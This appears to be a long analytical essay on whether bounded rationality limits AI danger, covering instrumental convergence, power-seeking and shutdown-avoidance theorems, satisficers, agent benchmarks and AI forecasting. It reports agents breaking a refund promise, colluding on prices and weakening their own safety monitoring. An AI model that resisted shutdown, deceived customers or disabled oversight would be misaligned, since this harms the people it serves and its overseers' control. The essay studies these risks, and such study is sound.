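So far the effort needed for each unit of work has been fixed, but the agent may be able to reduce it. Suppose an agent does one unit of work an hour and could double its speed by first spending 20 hours improving its software. With 100 hours available, it would do 160 units of work instead of 100. Improving the software first lets the agent do more work in total if it has more than 40 hours. An agent that needs only 19 units for a satiable goal shouldn't make the improvement, since it would reach the goal before the improvement was ready.

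Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called such tendencies drives and expected them to be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. His example is a robot that has to win as many chess games as possible. It needs computing power to choose its moves and could use money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro later wrote that this seemingly harmless goal gives the robot a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The robot also has a reason to resist being unplugged, because it could not win any more games.

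*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) called the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, getting smarter and acquiring resources, because these would help with a wide range of final goals. Even an agent that cared only about a small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to calculate better plans for that region and to defend it.

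Being bounded gives an agent one reason to want more computing power, if it knows it is missing better plans. A perfectly rational agent would gain nothing from a faster processor for choosing its actions, because by definition it already has unlimited calculation.

People who repeat Bostrom's thesis often leave out the conditions he attached to it. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain. Agents that can't easily acquire and use resources may find that expansion isn't worthwhile, and the same may be true of agents with equally powerful rivals. Bostrom's strongest conclusions are about a superintelligent agent without serious opposition.

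### What the theorems prove

For years these arguments were informal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave them a mathematical form. They defined the *power* of a state as the average value that an agent could achieve from there across many different goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can achieve starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't control. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among a hundred has about 0.99.

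Suppose a shop's AI manager can end up shut down, running a bakery or running a café, and its reward function assigns 10, 5 and 0 points to these outcomes in one of six possible orders. Shutdown gets the 10 points in two of them, so a manager that maximizes its reward stays in operation in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. If shutdown is a single final state and the agent can reach several others by staying on, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rearrangements of any reward function.

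The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent sees all of it. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although the paper acknowledges that developers don't pick reward functions at random. The paper only conjectures that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The assumption that the agent acts optimally is the weakest one for the argument about cheap computing, because Simon's side denies that real agents ever do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They proved similar results for agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, for satisficers, and for *quantilizers*, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best 10%.

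Suppose a satisficing manager chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 points. If shutdown is worth 0, the manager always stays on. If shutdown is worth 5 or 10, one other outcome is also acceptable, so the manager shuts down half the time. Averaged over the six orders, it stays on two-thirds of the time, the same as the maximizer.

But a manager that ignored the rewards and picked its outcome at random would also stay on two-thirds of the time. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side, not from how hard the agent tries. The theorem shows that satisficing gives no protection in this setting, but it doesn't show that a satisficer would resist being switched off.

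But an agent has to be competent enough to reach the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-making process *retargetable* if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An early learning method called DQN never left the first room, so rewarding it for treasure in other rooms could not redirect it there. A method that explored better would go wherever the treasure was. They speculate that more capable methods are generally more retargetable.

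Limited capacity protects people from this kind of power-seeking only while the agent is too weak to reach most outcomes. That protection can end long before the agent acts optimally.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical conclusion. He used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping the same desires, but no general reason to expect the agent to promote its own survival or acquire resources. Critics object that his models include no action like earning money now to spend later. That objection seems right about resources, which are useful because they make later choices better. Even so, Gallow's result shows that predictions about what such an agent will pursue depend on how a model represents its options, and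 don't follow from rationality alone.

### When a satisficer builds a maximizer

If maximizing is what makes open-ended goals dangerous, an obvious remedy is an agent that settles for enough. Stuart Armstrong argued against relying on this in a post called *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level, such as nine paperclips. Armstrong's main step is that a maximizer with the same utility function would do at least as well:

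expected utility with a maximizer ≥ expected utility with a satisficer

A satisficer that can rewrite its own program could reach its target level by becoming a maximizer, which may be easier than working out a complicated plan itself.

A commenter constructed a case in which the satisficer would have to become a maximizer. Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises the expected number to the nine Sally needs.

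However, Sally only needs to decide before the toss to refuse the nine paperclips, not to become a maximizer in general. A satisficer that judges whole plans instead of single choices could do that without changing.

Armstrong's definition also differs from Simon's, in which the agent stops at the first acceptable option. Simon's agent would never consider rewriting itself if it found an acceptable ordinary plan first. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that needs an expected nine paperclips would accept a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101, since that averages ten. An agent that gives no value to paperclips beyond the ninth would reject the gamble and make nine.

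The argument therefore shows that nothing in the definition of a satisficer stops it from turning into a maximizer. Despite the title, it doesn't prove that satisficers do so. Cheaper computation makes this more of a concern, because an agent that can search more plans is more likely to find ones its designers forgot to exclude.

### Making sure, and then making doubly sure

An agent may also keep going after it has done everything its goal requires. Bostrom considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had 32. It would never stop if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the same point about an AI told to make a million paperclips.

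Endless checking is a real problem only when checks cost practically nothing. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, each check catches half of the remaining mistakes, and success is worth 1. The agent makes 13 checks if each costs a millionth, and 23 if each costs a billionth. The same thousandfold fall in price would multiply the effort of an agent with the open-ended goal above by about a thousand, so an open-ended goal makes a large difference even at ordinary prices.

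In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong later proposed an agent that has to keep its expected utility within a range, such as between 4 and 6. A satisficer can always switch to maximizing and still meet its standard, but this agent would overshoot its range if it did. However, it could still toss a coin, carry out an extreme plan worth 10 on heads, and do nothing on tails. Its expected utility would then be 5, which is within the range, even though it has a 50% chance of carrying out the extreme plan. Armstrong accepts that this makes the design no safer than a satisficer in practice. One commenter suggested also limiting the variance, which would rule out this coin toss because its outcomes are so far apart.

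### Deadlines, impatience and smaller jobs

Reinforcement-learning agents often *discount* later rewards, giving each step slightly less weight than the one before. Bostrom explains that expansion can remain worthwhile to such an agent, because discounting reduces the present value of a future gain and the present value of what the agent gives up to achieve it by the same factor.

Suppose opening another shop costs £100,000 and brings in £150,000 a year later. An agent that discounts by 10% a year values that income at £135,000, so it opens the shop. Viewed from today, the same opportunity in 20 years' time has only 12% of the value, but discounting shrinks its cost and income equally, so the agent will open that shop too. At a discount of 40% a year, the income is worth £90,000 and the agent never expands. Whether it expands therefore depends on how impatient it is compared with how long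 an investment takes to pay off. Faster computing shortens some of these delays, so a discount rate that prevents expansion today might not prevent it later.

A deadline works differently, because nothing after it counts. The agent that could double its speed in 20 hours has no reason to do so in its last 40 hours. It does have a reason earlier, so a deadline protects people better if it is short compared with the time that useful investments take.

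Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the most developed case for avoiding open-ended goals altogether. It argues that people can get the benefits of very capable AI from services that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources and time. Somebody who wants a bridge can ask one system to design it, another to test the designs, and a third to plan the construction. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem similarly worked on statements they could finish proving.

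Even when each program finishes a limited task, somebody has to choose the next one. If a company uses a thousand such programs and always asks for more profit, the company as a whole has an open-ended goal, even though none of the programs does. People can still stop between tasks, which is very valuable. But they also have a reason to delegate the choice of tasks, because approving each step takes human time, which cheaper computing doesn't reduce.

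Another reply uses Simon's adjustable aspiration levels, which fall when an agent fails and rise when it succeeds. A manager that can't reach its sales target by ordinary means would lower the target rather than rob a bank. This works best for an agent at the limit of its ability. If an agent keeps succeeding, its target keeps rising. A manager that raised its target by 5% after every good year would go from £40,000 to about £65,000 in ten such years. With enough successes in a row, a satisficer of this kind gradually acquires an open-ended goal.

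### Gathering resources in a world too big to calculate

If agents can't find the best action, as Simon's reply holds, they could be more likely to seek resources. Constantin's *Big-World Intuitions* collects situations in which someone is small compared with the world around them and does better by following general rules than by calculating the effects of each action. One example is the early part of a game, when the best strategy is often to build up resources that will be useful in many later positions.

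She is writing about people and organisations, but the same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose ten different opportunities are equally likely to come up next year. A manager can buy special equipment that is worth 10 if they guess the right opportunity and nothing otherwise, or keep cash, which is worth 3 whatever happens. Guessing is worth only 1 on average, so the manager should keep the cash. They should buy the equipment only if they can predict the right opportunity more than 30% of the time.

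A bounded agent with an open-ended goal has good reason to gather generally useful resources when the world is too complex for it to predict exactly what it will need. Better forecasting would let it commit to particular plans instead. But if the world grows more complex as fast as the agent's forecasts improve, it never becomes able to commit and keeps accumulating resources.

Constantin's other examples are more reassuring. A small company in a big market does best by serving its customers rather than fighting its competitors, and anyone who deals with the same people repeatedly benefits from being trustworthy. A small agent can therefore gather resources by trading honestly, and often should. But she also says these rules fail for someone who is very powerful or close to winning. An agent that followed them only because they served its goal would have a reason to drop them as it grew.

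Chess is an imperfect example, because players have to respond to each other's moves from the start, and generally useful advantages still matter near the end. The boundary between a big world and a small one is therefore less clear than the examples suggest, but having resources still helps when the future is uncertain.

### What long-running agents do

Evidence from real AI agents is limited, partly because different causes can produce similar behaviour. An agent that maximizes keeps raising its score after it has enough. A persistent agent would stop once it finished, but before then it works around obstacles that should have made it stop. A confused agent does things that serve no goal.

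Simulated businesses come closest to testing an agent on an open-ended goal. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model runs a vending machine. The model emails suppliers, looks up products and checks how much money it has. It instructs a second agent to do the physical work, such as filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. Every action takes simulated time, and the model can choose to wait for the next day.

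The most striking failures involved confusion. In one run, the model acted as if its deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, couldn't restock, and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging its daily fee of $2, the model tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. An agent that gives up its business this way isn't maximizing profit or anything else. The breakdowns weren't clearly related to when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

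Newer models have performed better but have also behaved worse. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. Andon Labs, which makes these tests, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and it persuaded competitors to fix prices. This looks much more like maximization, but the result doesn't show what the model would do with a less extreme instruction or without the one-year deadline.

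Researchers have since built similar tests around online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which adds a test with many vending sites, notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. An agent with a low bank balance might have been confused, unlucky or scrupulous about refunds.

*BioBlue* (2025) tested the opposite kind of goal, where more is not better. Language models had to keep a simulated quantity near a target, as an animal does with its body temperature, or balance several needs at once. They often managed this for a while, then began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the others. They rarely recovered once this started, although some runs succeeded to the end.

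These failures are harder to dismiss as confusion because the models drifted towards larger quantities, while a confused agent should miss the target in both directions, like the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks. But a model that tends to copy its own recent actions would also keep increasing a quantity after doing so several times in a row. The experiment shows that a goal with a clear stopping point doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop there, but it doesn't show whether the model was pursuing a maximum.

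Agents in everyday use have also gone beyond their instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

This behaviour resembles what Omohundro (2009) predicted in *AGI-08 Talk*, that a capable system would treat barriers to improving itself as "problems to solve". But the agents were doing routine work, and neither case shows that they were pursuing more computing, more money or a higher score. An agent with an ordinary, finishable task might also remove whatever stood in its way. If that happened here, giving agents only goals they can fully satisfy would limit how long they work but not what they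 do to finish.

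## Does danger depend on nearness to the optimum or on a lead over people?

If Simon's reply is right, agents will stay far from the best possible action however cheap computing gets. Several writers have found arguments of this kind reassuring. They reason that AI systems face the same hard problems as people, and so won't get very far ahead of people.

But an agent can be far from the optimum and far ahead of people at the same time. Suppose a shop would make £25,000 a year under its human owner, £40,000 under an AI manager and £55,000 under a perfectly rational manager. The AI's optimality gap is £15,000, and so is its lead over the owner. In general,

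lead over people = room above human performance − optimality gap

where the room is the difference between what people achieve and what a perfectly rational agent would achieve, here £30,000.

Suppose the market becomes more complicated and offers more opportunities, so the three figures rise to £30,000, £70,000 and £100,000. The optimality gap has doubled to £30,000, as the reply implies, but the AI's lead over the owner has also grown, to £40,000. A wide gap guarantees a small lead only if the optimum is not far above human performance.

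### Problems that grow faster than linearly

The novelist Ramez Naam makes a reassuring argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He doubts that AIs could keep designing better AIs until one was vastly more intelligent than people, because he thinks most interesting problems get harder faster than linearly. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but chemists still can't exactly simulate molecules with more than a few electrons.

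Suppose designing an AI of intelligence N takes work proportional to N², and a team with an intelligence of 1 builds one with an intelligence of 2. That AI can do twice the team's work, so it can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, an improvement of about 40%. The next improvement is about 19%, and the whole series of improvements, including these two, only doubles the first AI's intelligence.

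The table compares Naam's example with two variations on it.

| Assumption | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work grows as N² | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Work grows as N^1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| Work grows as N², and computing doubles each time | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | None |

The second row also levels off, but only after a thousandfold improvement. The third row has no limit, because more computing makes up for the growing difficulty. Naam acknowledged in a follow-up post that his figures left out the benefit of new hardware over time, which is a serious omission for a question about cheap computing.

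Nobody knows the true exponent either. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the whole question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

Naam also points out that corporations are already superhuman intelligences. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, but each doubling still took about the same time. This is evidence against a sudden leap, but steady doubling can still produce an enormous lead.

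In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves described a related obstacle, the *complexity brake*. They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need increasingly specialized knowledge and complicated theories, so progress slows. Allen and Greaves expected this to delay AI for a very long time, because they thought nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of human thought. The brake may well slow neuroscience, but developers have since managed, without that understanding, to train systems that prove major theorems.

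### From hard problems to small consequences

Naam was mainly arguing against a sudden leap. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen fills in the steps needed to reach a stronger conclusion, that AI will never have large effects:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are computationally hard.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
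4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

The argument's conclusion is that if this is true of every AI, all of them together will also have only small consequences. Branwen accepts the logic but considers every premise questionable or false.

The first two premises rely on results about programs that must find the exact answer in every possible case. The travelling salesman problem shows that real cases can be much easier and that a nearly optimal answer is often enough. Branwen cites a program that planned the work of a set of satellites in a standard test. It translated the problem into a logical formula with about 20 million variables and 70 million conditions, then found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

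An agent can also change the problem. A self-driving car can measure distances with lasers, so it doesn't have to match a human driver's eyesight. Branwen quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, a gardener who can't forecast next month's rain can install a sprinkler.

Branwen's objection to the third premise is about constant factors. Two agents may face the same growth law while one runs thousands of times faster or buys thousands of times as many computers. This advantage still helps little with truly exponential problems that have no good shortcuts, so the third premise is close to true for those.

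The fourth premise is weak wherever agents compete. Suppose a shipping company takes in £100 million a year and spends £97 million. Better route planning that cuts its costs by 1.5% raises its profit from £3 million to about £4.5 million. Branwen also compares humans with cats. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons, and each additional neuron probably helped less than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, have remade much of the planet.

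The fifth premise doesn't account for advantages that accumulate. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. That difference gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

Finally, AI systems don't have to be better than people to change the world, because owners can copy them. An owner can copy a Go program in a moment, whereas producing a human Go champion takes millions of children who try the game and at least 15 years of training.

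These objections defeat the argument as a general proof, but they don't show that AI's lead will be large in any particular field. Branwen concludes that complexity theory offers little guidance, and that anyone who wants to establish limits on what AI can do must work out how computing power improves performance on actual tasks.

### What the defenders reply

Some readers thought Branwen's essay went too far. They replied that a problem's complexity class is usually a good guide to how much computing it takes, partly because programmers have already worked hard to reduce the constant factors in important problems. One supporter of the essay had said that complexity classes were almost no evidence about what AI could do, but withdrew the claim after this discussion. Another reader noticed that one of Branwen's examples of constant factors counts against the essay's argument. Quantum computers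 may scale better than ordinary computers when simulating chemistry, but each of their operations is much slower.

The post *10 quick takes about AGI* also denies that complexity theory sets practical limits on AI. In reply, one defender of such limits suggested that intelligence eventually comes down to trying possibilities, so the explosion in their number may set a soft limit on its power. Another objected that the world is chaotic, and that a planner can't calculate how people will react to a plan when it doesn't even know who will find out about it.

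The post's author answered that human engineers design processors and engines, even though trying designs at random would take far too long. A capable system could also run experiments when it can't calculate the answer, and would probably need fewer of them than people do. This seems right, but experiments take time, and people may notice them. As one defender put it, the harder a dangerous plan is to carry out, the easier it is to control, at least until safety research catches up. Hard problems may therefore give people more time, even if they don't limit AI's eventual lead.

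### Efficient relative to whom?

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that the limits of computation probably apply to human brains as well as machines. To defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with imperfect rules of thumb that were better than the imperfect ones evolution gave people. They wouldn't need to solve every hard problem quickly.

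The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this kind of comparison more precise. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as *efficient* relative to an observer if it never makes an error that the observer could systematically predict. The observer can't tell in advance whether the agent's estimates will be too high or too low, and can't think of a better way for the agent to achieve its goals. An agent may be efficient in only some fields.

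Chess programs are efficient relative to most people. If a good program makes a strange move, an ordinary player should assume the move is better than it looks. The program may still be far from perfect play, but the player can't exploit mistakes they can't find. Similarly, the AI manager that makes £40,000 is efficient relative to the shop's owner if the owner can't improve on any of its decisions, even though a profit of £55,000 is possible.

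Naam's corporations fail this test. Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive, because investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake.

KataGo, the Go program that lost to the ring-of-stones trick, had an enormous lead over people in normal games, but it was not efficient relative to anyone who knew the trick. An optimality gap protects people only to the extent that they can predict the agent's mistakes and exploit them.

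But an agent can be dangerous without being efficient in every field. In a comment on the Arbital page, one reader argued that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. An agent far better than people at breaking into computers could do great harm even if it played chess badly. A chess program's lead over people is harmless because the program can use it only to win at chess.

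### Where people leave room

How far AI can get ahead of people in any field therefore depends on how far people fall short of the best possible performance. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so AI can't gain a lead over good players there.

Chess leaves a lot of room for improvement on human play. Since chess is unsolved, nobody can measure how far the best programs are from perfect play, but people can't beat them. Branwen quotes an account of grandmasters' games from 2013, when even the best players were doing well if they chose the same move as the program Rybka 55% of the time. Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, was surprised at how far the grandmasters were from perfection. A lead over people can thus be easy to measure even if the optimality gap is unknown.

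Researchers have estimated how much room professional Go players have to improve. According to work by Choi and colleagues that Branwen cites, professionals lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning with every move. When two professionals play, their losses roughly cancel out. But if a professional began with a 50% chance against an opponent that made no such mistakes, that chance would fall to zero in about 42 moves, and each player often makes more than a hundred moves in a game.

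This estimate uses a Go program to judge the moves, so it measures how much better people could have played according to the program's evaluations. The true room for improvement could be larger, because the program is imperfect, and it may misjudge unusual positions such as KataGo's ring. Still, small losses on each move add up to an overwhelming advantage, which the fourth and fifth premises rule out.

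### A near tie in forecasting

AI may have much less room to outperform people at predicting world events. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple tools. They think that chance makes much of the error irreducible and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

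AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room for improvement may be small, but argues that there is no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It suggests that in 1980 professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters. Researchers later found individuals who did much better, and then found that combining many people's forecasts could do better still. Anyone who had declared a limit at any of these stages would have been wrong.

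The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested the prediction by having a team of its ten best bots compete with ten professional forecasters. It compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots give an event a 50% chance, the professionals give it 60%, and it happens, the bots score about −18. The table shows the bots' average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

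| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that, on a typical yes-or-no question, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

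### A ceiling or a passing moment?

The near tie may mean that both teams had reached the limit of what anyone could predict, or that the bots happened to be passing the professionals' level when Metaculus measured them. Chess programs passed the best people and kept improving.

Some evidence is consistent with a ceiling on forecasting performance. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but only one more by the summer, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Another test, ForecastBench, includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it. Market prices might therefore be close to the best anyone can do, although this kind of test could also miss small improvements.

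But a slowdown near zero could also be a coincidence, since one season is short. The individual rankings also suggest that the bots had room to improve. In the summer, four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, though that could have been luck.

More computing also still helped some bots in spring. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares eight pairs of simple bots that differed only in how long their language model reasoned. The longer-reasoning bot did better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, it scored 11.3 points against other simple bots, compared with 4.6 for the standard version. These bots' performance was therefore not yet limited by how predictable the world is. But the best of them finished 18th in the full tournament, so the result doesn't show whether the top bots would have gained as much.

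Other comparisons suggest that AI's parity with the best people may be temporary. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, changed his mind a year later. He reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in August 2026 a bot was leading Metaculus's summer tournament for people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had reached rough parity with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute thinks AI may still surpass them. However, the benchmark's human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes.

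Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has caught up with human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the forecasts of an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, while the company's forecasters can ignore news that doesn't matter. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer and admits that its evidence from client work is a small sample. But if it is right, people still have knowledge that the bots lack, and neither has reached the limit of forecasting accuracy.

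The evidence suggests that forecasting has much less room above human performance than chess or Go, but doesn't show that there is none left. Even if AI and people stayed tied in accuracy, AI could still lead in speed and volume. The professionals had three days for each question, while each question was open to the bots for only an hour and a half. Adding more bots to the team doesn't make it more accurate, since a team of all 274 in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals. But an organization with enough computing could have the ten best bots answer thousands of questions a day, far more than ten people could.
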